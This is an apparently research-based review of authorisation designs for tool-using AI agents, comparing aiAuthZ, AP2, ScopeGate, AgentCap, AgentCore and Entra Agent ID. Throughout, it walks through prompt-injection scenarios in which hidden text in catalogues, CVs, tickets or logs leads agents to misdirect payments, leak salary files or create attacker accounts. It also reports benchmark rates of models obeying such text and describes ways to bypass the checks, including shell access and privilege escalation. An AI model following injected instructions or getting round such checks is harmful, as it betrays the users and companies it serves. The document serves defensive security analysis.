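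In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high. They found no complete public installation, so they built their own and carried out attacks covering all eight. They conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated what the agent read beforehand. For example, hidden text in a product catalogue might lead the agent to identify a $180 pair of shoes as the cheapest available. The merchant signs the true price, Alice sees it and approves, and every signature is valid. Alice has at least seen what she will pay, whereas in aiAuthZ she sees only her own message.

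Alice may also want the agent to buy something while she is away, such as shoes once the price drops below $100. Version 0.2 lets her sign limits in advance, including permitted merchants, items and amounts. The agent then signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check it against her limits. A hijacked agent can still choose any purchase within those limits.

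| Design | What the user approves | What a hijacked agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | Her own message | Any tool call her policy allows while the message is active |
| AP2, user present | One exact purchase | Which purchase to show her |
| AP2, user absent | Limits on purchases | Any purchase within the limits |

The limits also work only if each one is enforced. AP2 forbids an agent to approve several purchases at once under the same signed limits, but this rule depends on the compliance of an agent that may be an attacker. AP2 does suggest that ordinary code should check each purchase before the agent's key signs it. The payment companies may reject the duplicates, but the protocol does not require them to.

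Purchases are unusually well suited to signed actions because they are fairly rare and each has a price and a payee that a person can check at a glance. Signing each file read would be less convenient, since an agent may read 20 files to answer one question. A company could reasonably accept signed messages for reading files and require a signed action for payments, salary changes and anything else that is hard to undo.

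### What the tests isolated

Kodathala reports that with the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any of the 15 models described earlier. Without it, the models varied widely in how many attacks they refused. Qwen3 Max, the only one that did not complete all eight, refused one of four. More expensive models did not reliably refuse more attacks. Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive, refused half, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 38% at about a twentieth of the cost. A separate classifier for harmful content flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the others looked like ordinary requests.

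This result was almost inevitable, because Kodathala fixed the caller's role as "non-owner" in advance and every attack needed a tool that only owners may use. As he acknowledges, the policy would have denied those calls whatever the model wrote. The test is good evidence that the choice of model no longer affects the outcome once a check outside the model covers the dangerous tool. It provides no evidence about the signatures because they played no part in the test.

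Another test hid an instruction to leak data in a long, harmless log. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused the instruction when the log was about 500 tokens long but followed it at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. Across five models, the gateway blocked all 12 attempts because it checks the caller and the call without reading the text around them. This is an advantage over relying on the model's attention, though here too it was the policy that blocked the calls.

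Kodathala tested what identity adds by comparing the gateway with two reduced designs on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, the study in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents. He modelled the reduced designs on two other systems, but wrote the policy logic himself and did not run the original software.

| Design | Cases blocked, out of nine |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with identity and argument rules | 9 |
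| Argument rules without user identity, modelled on Open Agent Passport | 4 |
| Delegation tokens without argument rules, modelled on Agent Identity Protocol | 0 |

In the five cases that the argument rules missed, a stranger used a tool in a way that would have been fine for the owner. Rules that don't check who is asking must allow such a call for everyone or forbid it for everyone. The zero for delegation tokens is less informative, because their designers expect companies to combine them with a policy and Kodathala tested them without one.

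The comparison supports checking the user's identity, but not necessarily signing every message. A login token from a trusted issuer, combined with the same policy, would also have distinguished the stranger from the owner and might well have blocked all nine cases. Showing the value of signing each message would require testing against an attacker who had stolen a login token or was trying to act for someone who had stopped typing, and none of these tests included one.

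There is less evidence that the signatures work. The software passes all 58 of its automated tests, some of which cover forged signatures, reused nonces and attempts to join another user's session. Kodathala also ran the gateway on a separate virtual machine with a real copy of OpenClaw. A non-owner signed a message, the gateway verified it, and a shell command sent for that user was denied. He did not test a full destructive attack on an unprotected machine, because it could have caused real damage.

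The delay aiAuthZ adds is unlikely to put companies off. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to answer. These figures seem to exclude the network trip to a gateway on another machine, which would probably take longer than the decision but still much less time than the model.

In the most instructive test, verifying the user's identity could not stop the attacks. The test used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office and banking tasks while exposed to hidden text meant to divert it. Kodathala ran the banking tasks with two models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using 20 combinations of task and attack for each. The hidden text reached the agent while it was working for the legitimate user, so even a perfect signature would only have confirmed that she was the active user. He therefore gave the gateway a list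 of known payees, and it blocked all seven calls that served the attacker.

Kodathala credits the list of payees and says that any system with the same list would have blocked the same calls. That seems right for the payments, but two of the seven calls were password changes, which the list could not have caught, so some other rule must have stopped those.

Neither model let an attack succeed even with no defence, so the gateway had little room to improve on them. Gemini did worse with spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and sent the attacker's payment in two of 20 runs.

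The list also made the gateway block one legitimate payment to a new payee. This lowered clean utility, the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody is attacking, from 100% to 80% for both models. If one payment accounts for 20 percentage points, there were probably only five such tasks, so the size of the drop means little. But the problem will recur in any company that pays new suppliers, because a fixed list can't distinguish a new supplier from a thief. Since the person paying can often tell which it is, a first payment to an unknown account is a good candidate for the kind of approval AP2 uses, in which the payer sees the payee and the amount before signing.

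## ScopeGate and AgentCap: trusting the runtime but not the model

Like aiAuthZ, ScopeGate and AgentCap check every tool call against rules the model cannot change, but they do not try to verify who the user is. They trust the runtime, including anything it has recorded about the user, and distrust only what the model writes. This approach suits attacks like those in the AgentDojo banking tests, where a list of known payees stopped the attacker's payments but a signature from the user would have stopped none.

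### The case for trusting the runtime

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the June 2026 paper that introduced ScopeGate, assumes an attacker who "controls content, not code". This attacker can write an email, a support ticket or a web page that the model will read, but can't modify the runtime, the tools or the policy.

Attackers of this kind are probably more common. Any job applicant can send text to a company's assistant, whereas changing the assistant's code requires a software flaw, a stolen credential or a poisoned download.

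An assistant that follows injected text also usually acts with the real user's permissions, as when the payroll officer asks hers to summarise a CV that contains hidden text. Proving who she is would not stop that attack, so the company needs rules about what the assistant may do for her.

A companion benchmark by the same researcher measured how often models attempt an unauthorized call after reading such text. The average was 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 leading ones, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Wording made a large difference. When the text presented the dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task instead of as a crude command, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28% to 100% and Mistral Large's from 3% to 46%, but the rate for Latam-GPT, tested in Spanish, fell from 24% to 4%. One person wrote all the test cases and each lasted a single turn, so the rates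 are only a rough guide.

### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

Runtimes commonly control which tools the model can use. The ScopeGate paper calls this capability gating. Per-call authorization is a further check on whether a particular call, with its actual arguments, is allowed.

For example, an online shop gives its assistant the tool `update_payout_account`, which changes the bank account that receives the shop's income. Hidden text leads the model to call it with the account `acct_ATTACKER_999`. Capability gating allows the call because the shop offered the tool, and a format check allows it because the argument has the right format, so only a check on the value itself would stop it.

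The paper audited the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents and found that none of them checked argument values against a policy by default:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by name, usually check the format of the arguments, and run it. Developers can add a step in which a person approves calls, but they have to set it up themselves.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the tool exists. If it doesn't, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and does not treat it as a security event.
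- **Stripe Agent Toolkit**, from the payments company Stripe, lets developers restrict the available actions and the permissions of the API key. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, currency or customer the model wrote.

In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal code changed the payout account to the attacker's, and ScopeGate refused the identical call.

The paper does not call these defaults vulnerabilities, which seems fair. A general toolkit cannot include a rule for which bank accounts a particular shop trusts, so the shop's developers have to write it. But a toolkit could block a payment tool until they have written it.

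The audit did not cover Stripe's hosted MCP server. According to Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation, that server can require a person to approve refunds and outgoing payments. The requirement depends on the action as well as the tool's name, because one tool, `stripe_api_write`, covers many actions. The agent gives the user a link to review the request on Stripe's website, where a hijacked agent cannot respond on her behalf.

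### ScopeGate's five checks

ScopeGate applies five checks in order, none of which involves a language model:

1. **Scope.** The policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have a value from its approved list. For `update_payout_account`, the list might contain only the shop's own account.
3. **Money ceiling.** An amount must be a finite number between zero and a limit.
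4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require a key from the application that identifies the operation, which helps prevent the same payment from going through twice.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

An early version let through NaN ("not a number") as an amount because checking whether NaN exceeds a limit always returns false. The researcher's own tests caught this.

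The ceiling applies to each call separately, and the published procedure keeps no running total. A dishonest customer on the approved list for refunds could apparently collect several refunds, each just under the ceiling, if the application supplied a new key for each one.

A model must not write any part of ScopeGate's policy, even in a draft prepared in advance. If a model could suggest accounts for the approved list, an attacker could use hidden text to get their own account onto it.

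ScopeGate blocked all 48 hand-written attempts to bypass it, including ones that used invisible characters, look-alike letters and arguments of the wrong type. Another model, GLM-5.2, then attacked it for 40 rounds, with ScopeGate's reason for each refusal as feedback. GLM-5.2 produced 29 unauthorized calls, all of which ScopeGate refused, as well as nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones.

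An exact comparison with a short list is hard to fool, so these results are mainly evidence that the code works. They do not measure how well a real company would write its lists. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still pass a test this small about one time in 18.

### A signed permission for each call

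ScopeGate's lists would block a first payment to a new supplier, as aiAuthZ's payee list did. AgentCap can allow one because its policy takes into account where an argument came from. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a policy engine that issues a signed token, called a capability, for a tool call it approves. A separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. In the paper's sample banking policy, the capability to send money lasts 30 seconds, works once, and is issued only to an agent that already holds the capability to check the balance.

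The same policy prevents untrusted text from determining who receives a payment. AgentCap records which values appeared in the user's request and which appeared only in untrusted text, such as an email. A payment to a new supplier can go ahead if the user typed the account number, but AgentCap refuses it if the number appears only in an email.

A rule like this could also block the email if the model follows an instruction in the CV to send the salary table to an outside address, because that address isn't in the payroll officer's request. The company could also forbid any session from holding both the capability to read salaries and the capability to send external email.

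Each request must also state an intent from an approved list, such as `pay_bill`. This protection is weaker because the model writes the intent, and hidden text could lead it to write one the policy accepts. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that a stated intent is not evidence of a good purpose.

An agent can pass a capability to another agent in the same session if the policy permits it. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further handovers allowed. The new capability, marked with primes, must satisfy

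a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

For example, an agent that may book leave three times in the next minute could let a helper book leave once in the next 30 seconds. The helper could not cancel leave or give itself more time. Because d falls at each handover, the chain must end.

Because the action and resource stay the same, this rule limits how often and for how long the helper can act, but not which records it can reach. For example, an agent with a capability to read all salary records could not use it to give a helper access to only one of them.

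AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8. By default, every refusal cuts the score by 30%, and AgentCap isolates the agent after three refusals in a row. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so an agent at the starting score would lose that ability after one refusal, which lowers its score to 0.56. Each normal result then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal results before it could send money again. An attacker might therefore be able to stop a company from paying its bills by provoking a single refused call.

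### What AgentCap's tests found

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
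| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 69.9% |

Without attacks, AgentCap lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each of its checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only required the model to write a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. The same gaps presumably existed when GPT-5.4 ran under these policies, so the model probably contributed to the two zeros along with AgentCap.

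The researchers fixed the policies before the tests and wrote no rules for particular attacks, which makes the results more convincing. But they could base the policies on the benchmarks' own descriptions of tools and tasks, and a company rarely has such a complete list of what its staff will ask for. They also ran each test once and did not include attackers who adapted to the defence.

### Letting a model write the permissions

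*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to turn the user's request into permissions, so nobody has to write a policy for each kind of task. The model receives only the request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, so hidden text in a document cannot influence the initial permissions. A permission can require a payment's recipient to come from the bill the user mentioned, even if she never typed the account number. ScopeGate bans model-written policy, so it would not allow permissions generated this way.

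Any error in the request then carries over into the permissions. In one set of tests, ToolFence in its strictest form allowed five of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from a task in which the user's request listed the attacker's account as her new landlord's.

Li and colleagues assume that another part of the system has already "authenticated" the request. If the runtime attributed Bob's request to Alice, ToolFence would write permissions that suit Bob's task, and the assistant could carry out the task with Alice's accounts.

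### The user's name in the trusted context

The ScopeGate paper's definition of per-call authorization takes into account who is making the request. But its published procedure uses only the tool call, the policy and a "trusted context" from the application, and it reads only the idempotency key from that context. AgentCap's capabilities name an agent and a session, but no person.

Everyone who shares an assistant therefore gets the same permissions unless a further rule distinguishes between users. In the 300-person company, the approved list for a `read_salary` tool would have to include all 300 employees because the payroll officer needs to look up everyone's salary. If the engineer asked for her manager's salary, ScopeGate would allow the call.

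The company could fix this with a separate policy for each user, but then a program would have to choose the policy, most likely by looking up the user's name in the context. LangChain's documentation has an example of how an application supplies such a name when it starts an agent:

```python
context=Context(user_name="John Smith")
```

This line would work the same whether the application got the name from a verified login, a web form or the wrong person's session. The name is a runtime claim, which the word "trusted" makes easy to overlook. LangChain's hosted Agent Server can also give tools information about an authenticated user, but LangChain notes that this information is missing when an agent runs elsewhere. A developer could prevent sensitive tools from running without it.

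If a bug put the payroll officer's name in the engineer's session, the runtime would load the payroll officer's policy, and the request for the manager's salary would pass all five of ScopeGate's checks.

Stripe's software has a similar gap for platforms that handle payments for many businesses. The platform's agent sends the platform's own API key with a `Stripe-Account` header that identifies the business. Stripe does not support OAuth for this arrangement. The Stripe Agent Toolkit has an `account` context setting for the same purpose. If the application enters the wrong account and the platform's key has access to that account, the agent works on another business's data. Amazon's AgentCore has the same weakness when an application declares a user ID.

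*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents an authorization layer and proves properties of its core in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The layer can enforce a rule such as "send this report to Alice, at most once" across a whole task. But the application has to supply the "authenticated user's task", so even these proofs do not cover whether the application has identified the right user.

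### When the trusted context is good enough

The simplest safe case is one user per process, as when each employee has her own OpenClaw gateway. A wrong name in the context might mislabel a log entry, but it would not give access to anyone else's records. *Agentao*, a runtime meant mainly for a person's own machine, takes this approach. It uses the tool, its arguments, the runtime's state and the policy to decide whether to allow a call, refuse it or ask for confirmation, and does not take the user's identity as a separate input.

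Like other runtime claims, the context is also good enough for a shared assistant if all its users have the same permissions. If their permissions differ, it is still good enough when ordinary code copies the user's name from a verified login and the model's tools can't reach that code, the policy or the context.

An agent that can run commands may not meet this last condition. Hidden text can lead the model to write a program, which gives an attacker who controlled only content control of code as well. In its tests, ScopeGate ran inside the application. The paper argues that it can run anywhere as long as every call goes through it and the model cannot reach the policy, but a shell on the same machine could let the model bypass ScopeGate and reach the policy. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues warn that Agenra's separation between the agent and the policy does not hold against arbitrary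 Python code in the same process. Kodathala objects to permission checks inside the runtime for the same reason.

ScopeGate can also run as a gateway on a separate machine. This would put the policy out of the attacker's reach, but the attacker could still send the gateway a false name from the runtime unless the gateway required a user proof.

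## What the cases share and where they differ

In the table below, the "calling program" is the agent runtime or whatever takes its place: an outside chat program in the ServiceNow case, a cloud service in the Microsoft case and the company's application in the Amazon case. AgentCore has two rows because it accepts two kinds of evidence.

| Case | Who names the active user | What backs the name | Inside the trust boundary | Exposure if an attacker takes over the calling program |
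|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, before the fix | The calling program | A secret that all customers shared | Everyone who had the secret | Every user at every customer with these providers |
| Microsoft's actor tokens | The calling service | The service's word | Every service that could get such a token | Everyone in the organisation, at one destination |
| AgentCore, declared ID | The company's application | The application's word | The application and AWS | Every user of the agent |
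| AgentCore, signed token | The company's login system | The login system's signature | The login system and AWS | Users whose tokens the application holds |
| OpenClaw | Nobody, by default | Permission to write to the assistant | The gateway and everyone who can write to it | Everything the gateway can reach |
| OAuth token exchange | The token issuer | The issuer's signature | The issuer and the receiving tool | Users whose login tokens the runtime holds, at destinations the issuer allows |
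| aiAuthZ | The user | A code computed with her key | The gateway and the user's device | Users with an active message, if every tool is behind the gateway |
| ScopeGate and AgentCap | The application, if anyone | The application's word | The policy, the tools and the code that checks calls | Up to everything the tools' credentials allow |

The exposure depends mostly on who specifies the user's identity, and it is usually much larger when the calling program does so than when a login system or the user herself does. OpenClaw is different because its gateway has only one operator, so there is no other user to specify.

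A stronger credential for the calling program does not restrict which user it can name. Microsoft's signed actor tokens let the caller name any user, just as ServiceNow's fixed password did.

With both signed tokens and signed messages, the runtime can still attach Alice's proof to Bob's request. Of the designs described so far, only approval of the exact action, as in the Agent Payments Protocol, prevents this.

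A company whose agent reads text from strangers and serves people with different permissions needs both proof of who the user is and rules about tool calls, like the ones in ScopeGate and AgentCap. Of these cases, aiAuthZ is the clearest attempt to combine the two.

Designers can at least say which claims they check. *ZeroGate* (2026), which describes signed passes for agents' actions, calls the holder and session named in a pass "assertions supplied by the trusted adapter". The signature shows who issued the pass, but not that the program presenting it is the named holder. Someone who knew only that the pass was signed could easily assume it showed both.

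### When the active user is an administrator

All these systems have administrators who issue credentials and set policy, but some make it much easier for an agent to do those things itself. ServiceNow's example agent could assign roles because it could create a record in any table. A Microsoft service with an actor token for the directory could also assign roles by naming an administrator as the user it was acting for. OpenClaw's agent can probably change its gateway's settings, since by default it can run commands on the same machine.

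With AgentCore and token exchange, whether an agent can reach the control plane depends on what the company grants. An agent whose AWS role can edit other roles has that access, no matter how carefully AWS verifies its users. aiAuthZ keeps the control plane on a separate machine with a separate login. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* requires ScopeGate's policy to stay fixed throughout a conversation, so that a model misled early on cannot loosen the rules for later calls.

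A separate login protects little if the agent may act with an administrator's permissions. Suppose an IT administrator asks an assistant that can create accounts to summarise a support ticket, and the ticket contains hidden instructions to create an account for an attacker. The attacker doesn't need the administrator's login to the control plane, because the assistant is already acting for her and can create the account itself. Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway would also allow the call if its policy gave owners this tool, because he excludes an owner's own destructive actions from what aiAuthZ is meant to prevent.

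An administrator's exposure should include every permission she can grant. The usual count omits these and so understates the danger. In the 300-person company, the IT administrator can read her own salary record and book her own leave, like any engineer. If she and three engineers are active, user proofs seem to limit the attacker to eight of the 600 permissions, plus her administrative functions. But if one of those functions issues user credentials, he can issue himself one for every employee and gain all 600 permissions. He can keep using those credentials after the company has removed him from the runtime.

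Microsoft now limits what an agent can do even for an administrator. Entra Agent ID gives agents their own kind of identity in Microsoft's directory. According to Microsoft, nobody can assign an agent the most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, and administrators cannot consent to certain permissions for one. The blocked permissions include one that would let an agent use the directory as the signed-in user. If C is the set of permissions that agents may have, an agent acting for user u can use at most

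Priv(u) ∩ C,

the permissions that are in both sets. The limit matters most for administrators, because they have the most permissions outside C.

Microsoft also lets administrators block all agents, or allow only named ones, through Conditional Access. They had no such control over actor tokens.

The limit has gaps, however. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) describes an attempt to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent. Microsoft blocked 97, but Compass Security judged six of those it allowed dangerous enough to threaten the whole organisation. One of the blocked permissions lets its holder manage all applications, but an agent could still get a different permission that allows many of the same changes, including adding credentials.

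In a demonstration, Compass Security started from the account of someone who owned an agent's "blueprint", the template that holds its credentials. The owner could add a new credential, log in as the agent and use one of the allowed permissions to make their own account a Global Administrator. Microsoft would not let the agent hold that role but let it give the role to a person.

A misled agent may also be able to issue credentials for other agents. Microsoft allows agents to hold the AI Administrator role, and in Compass Security's tests that role could add credentials to an agent's blueprint. The risk depends on whether the role works the same way when an agent holds it.

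Even the people who manage agents had too much power for a time. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes how people with that role could take ownership of applications unrelated to agents, and so gain their permissions. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Entra ID Role Flaw* (2026) dates the report of the flaw to 1 March and the completed fix to 9 April.

The safest approach is to leave administrative tools out of shared agents. Administrators can use the assistant from an ordinary account and log in separately to the control plane when they need to change something. If an agent has to help with such changes, it can draft them for an administrator to review and apply there. AppOmni also recommends reviewing new agents before deployment and checking regularly for unused ones, which ServiceNow flags after 90 days.

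### Work with no user present

User proofs work best when the user has recently logged in or typed something. But the payroll officer may want a list of salary changes at six every Monday morning, before she is awake. She may also start a three-hour task with a login token that lasts one hour.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that a token can expire in the middle of a task or remain valid after the task is finished. Making tokens last longer solves the first problem but worsens the second. A call that was reasonable as the first step may also no longer be reasonable as the fiftieth, perhaps because the user has changed her instructions.

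Companies have three main alternatives:

| Option | What the authorization layer has to trust | What an attacker gains by taking over the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| A system identity with its own permissions | The program's credential and the administrator who chose its permissions | The system identity's permissions |
| A stored delegation from the user | Her earlier consent, and the service that stores it | Every delegation the runtime can use |
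| A fresh approval for each action | The approval channel and the user's attention | Approved actions not yet carried out |

**A system identity** does not refer to any user, so there is no user's name to falsify. Microsoft's example is an agent that draws organisation charts and can read every employee's profile but not change any. The identity becomes a confused deputy if people can direct it to do things they could not do themselves. The payroll officer's Monday job has the same problem if its list goes to a shared folder, because the job is allowed to read salaries and the folder's other readers are not.

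aiAuthZ has a "system" role for automated accounts, but each still needs a key. Some program has to sign the job's message at six o'clock. If the runtime holds that key, it can sign whenever it likes, so a small separate scheduler should hold it instead.

**A stored delegation** keeps the job tied to a person. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a document, signed by the agent's owner, that names the agent and sets its maximum permissions, its schedule and a firm expiry date. The agent then gets separate, short-lived authority for each run. This is much safer than giving the runtime a long-lived token.

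Suppose 40 employees ask the assistant to check their own salary records for errors overnight. If the runtime stores their delegations, an attacker who takes it over during the night gains all 40 permissions, even though nobody is logged in. If a separate service stores the delegations and releases authority only for scheduled runs, the attacker gains only the permissions needed for runs that happen while he controls the runtime.

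A saved approval can also remain in force after the reason for it has passed. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how eight coding agents store users' approvals. Four turned an approval into a reusable rule, ranging in scope from one exact command to a whole tool. In tests of six models on 508 AgentDojo attacks, saved approvals raised the attackers' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. In 55 further cases with three real coding agents, the average rise was 24.9 percentage points.

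The users in these tests had good reasons for each approval when they gave it, and the software applied its rules correctly. However, the researchers chose the earlier tasks so that the approvals would cover the later attack. The increases therefore show what a patient attacker might achieve, but they are weaker evidence about the risk from approvals that build up by chance.

The authorization layer should also check at each run that the user still has the permissions she delegated. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) lets certificates that describe what a user wants reduce an agent's authority but never add to it. If a stored delegation followed the same rule, the Monday job would lose access to salaries when the payroll officer moved to another department. The agent could still exceed her request while staying within her permissions, so the delegation still has to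 be narrow.

Users also need a way to cancel a delegation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revoking one should invalidate active credentials and stop pending automated runs. Token exchange does neither by itself.

**A fresh approval** gives the best evidence that the user wants the action now, as long as she knows what she is approving. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system, SUDP, that ties each approval to a standard description of one operation. Surapani and colleagues propose also showing the user which sources influenced the request, and letting her narrow or edit it as well as accept or refuse it. If hidden text in a CV led to a payment request, for example, seeing the CV listed as a source might make her suspicious.

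Approving requests takes attention, and Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to choose "remember my approval", which replaces fresh approvals with a stored one. The user may also be asleep when a job needs her approval. The job then has to wait, and the request should expire if she does not answer.

For the Monday list, the payroll officer could store a delegation that lets the job read salary changes and send them only to her. Her three-hour task could use a similar delegation that expires when the task ends, and it could pause for a fresh approval before it pays anyone. Surapani and colleagues recommend a similar division, with narrow tokens for low-risk reading and renewed approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

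### What the protections cost

Every check that the researchers timed took less than a millisecond, so computing time is a minor burden. The larger burdens fall on administrators and users.

A company that uses aiAuthZ has to deliver a secret key to each of its 300 employees, protect the gateway's copies and replace keys when people lose their devices. With token exchange, the issuer holds one signing key and each tool needs only the matching public key. Many companies already run a login system that can issue signed tokens, so token exchange is usually the easiest way to prove who the user is. Giving each employee a separate OpenClaw gateway requires no new kind of key, but the company has to maintain 300 gateways.

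Token exchange can add logins. If each of the 300 employees approves connections to five outside MCP servers, the company starts with 1,500 approval screens. A shared company login could remove many of these. aiAuthZ's signatures add no logins if the user's software signs automatically. But the company can't add signing to Slack, so it has to change chat programs or trust a bridge.

In the tests of aiAuthZ and AgentCap, legitimate work was lost mostly because of rules about tool calls, not identity checks. Neither test measured how often a task stops because a user's proof has expired, though this could be the more common annoyance in daily use.

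Companies can find some of these problems before employees do. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao include a program that checks an AgentCap policy before anyone uses it. The program reports legitimate tasks that the rules make impossible and dangerous combinations of actions that they allow, such as reading sensitive data and sending messages outside the company. Someone must list the legitimate tasks first, and the program cannot detect when the policy treats the wrong source as trusted.

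### One tool call in three settings

Suppose that a payroll officer's assistant has written this call:

`send_file(file="payroll-july", to="accounts@example.com")`

The address might belong to the company's accountant or to a thief. The authorization layer needs different evidence about the user depending on who else uses the assistant.

If the payroll officer has a personal assistant on her own gateway, with credentials that work only for her, the layer only has to check that the request came through her paired device or chat account. A signed token would add little, because nobody else's permissions are available to misuse. For a single agent with fixed tools in one organisation, Surapani and colleagues likewise treat detailed records of delegation as less urgent than identifying the agent and checking each call.

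The main danger is that she asked for something else and a document supplied the address. The layer should allow the call if the address is on her list of approved recipients or appears in her own message. Otherwise, it should prompt her on her phone to approve the file and the address.

**A shared team agent.** Now suppose the payroll officer shares the assistant with the engineer and three colleagues in a team chat. The layer has to identify which of the five made a request, because only she may send payroll files. A display name or a name written by the model is useless for this. The chat platform's permanent account ID is reasonable evidence for booking leave if a small program without a language model passes it on. For salaries, the company should require a signed token or a signed message, so that an attacker who takes over the runtime cannot impersonate the payroll officer just by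 giving her name.

Even then, the runtime could attach the payroll officer's proof to the engineer's request, an easy mistake in a shared conversation. The layer should therefore ask her for approval on her own phone before the file leaves the company. If the engineer made the request, she will see a transfer she never asked for. Requiring this for every message would be excessive, but payroll files probably leave the company only about once a month.

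**A service for many companies.** Suppose a payroll provider runs one assistant for 200 companies of 300 people each. If it accepted runtime claims, an attacker who took over the runtime would gain 120,000 permissions, 600 at each company. The provider also can't easily tell who works for its customers. Each customer's login system should therefore sign a token that identifies the employee, and the provider should accept it only for that customer's data.

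The layer must identify the company from the verified token and check that the file `payroll-july` belongs to it. The file name chosen by the model doesn't identify the company, since all 200 companies may have a file with that name. Azure AD Graph did not make a similar check between organisations. A separate runtime for each customer would limit a takeover to one company, but the provider would have to run 200 of them. The provider should also let each customer's administrators set policy only for their own company, and should not give the assistant the access that provider staff have to all 200 companies.

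No single company controls the whole arrangement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs from agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, where none can control the whole system. The provider and its customers would have to agree on what a token contains, how long it lasts and who investigates a disputed transfer.

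Cancelling access is especially difficult. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way for a cancellation to reach every organisation involved in a task. If the payroll officer's employer dismisses her at noon and her token lasts an hour, the provider may keep accepting it until nearly one o'clock. The provider could send the approval request for the payroll file through the employer's login system, which would no longer let her in.
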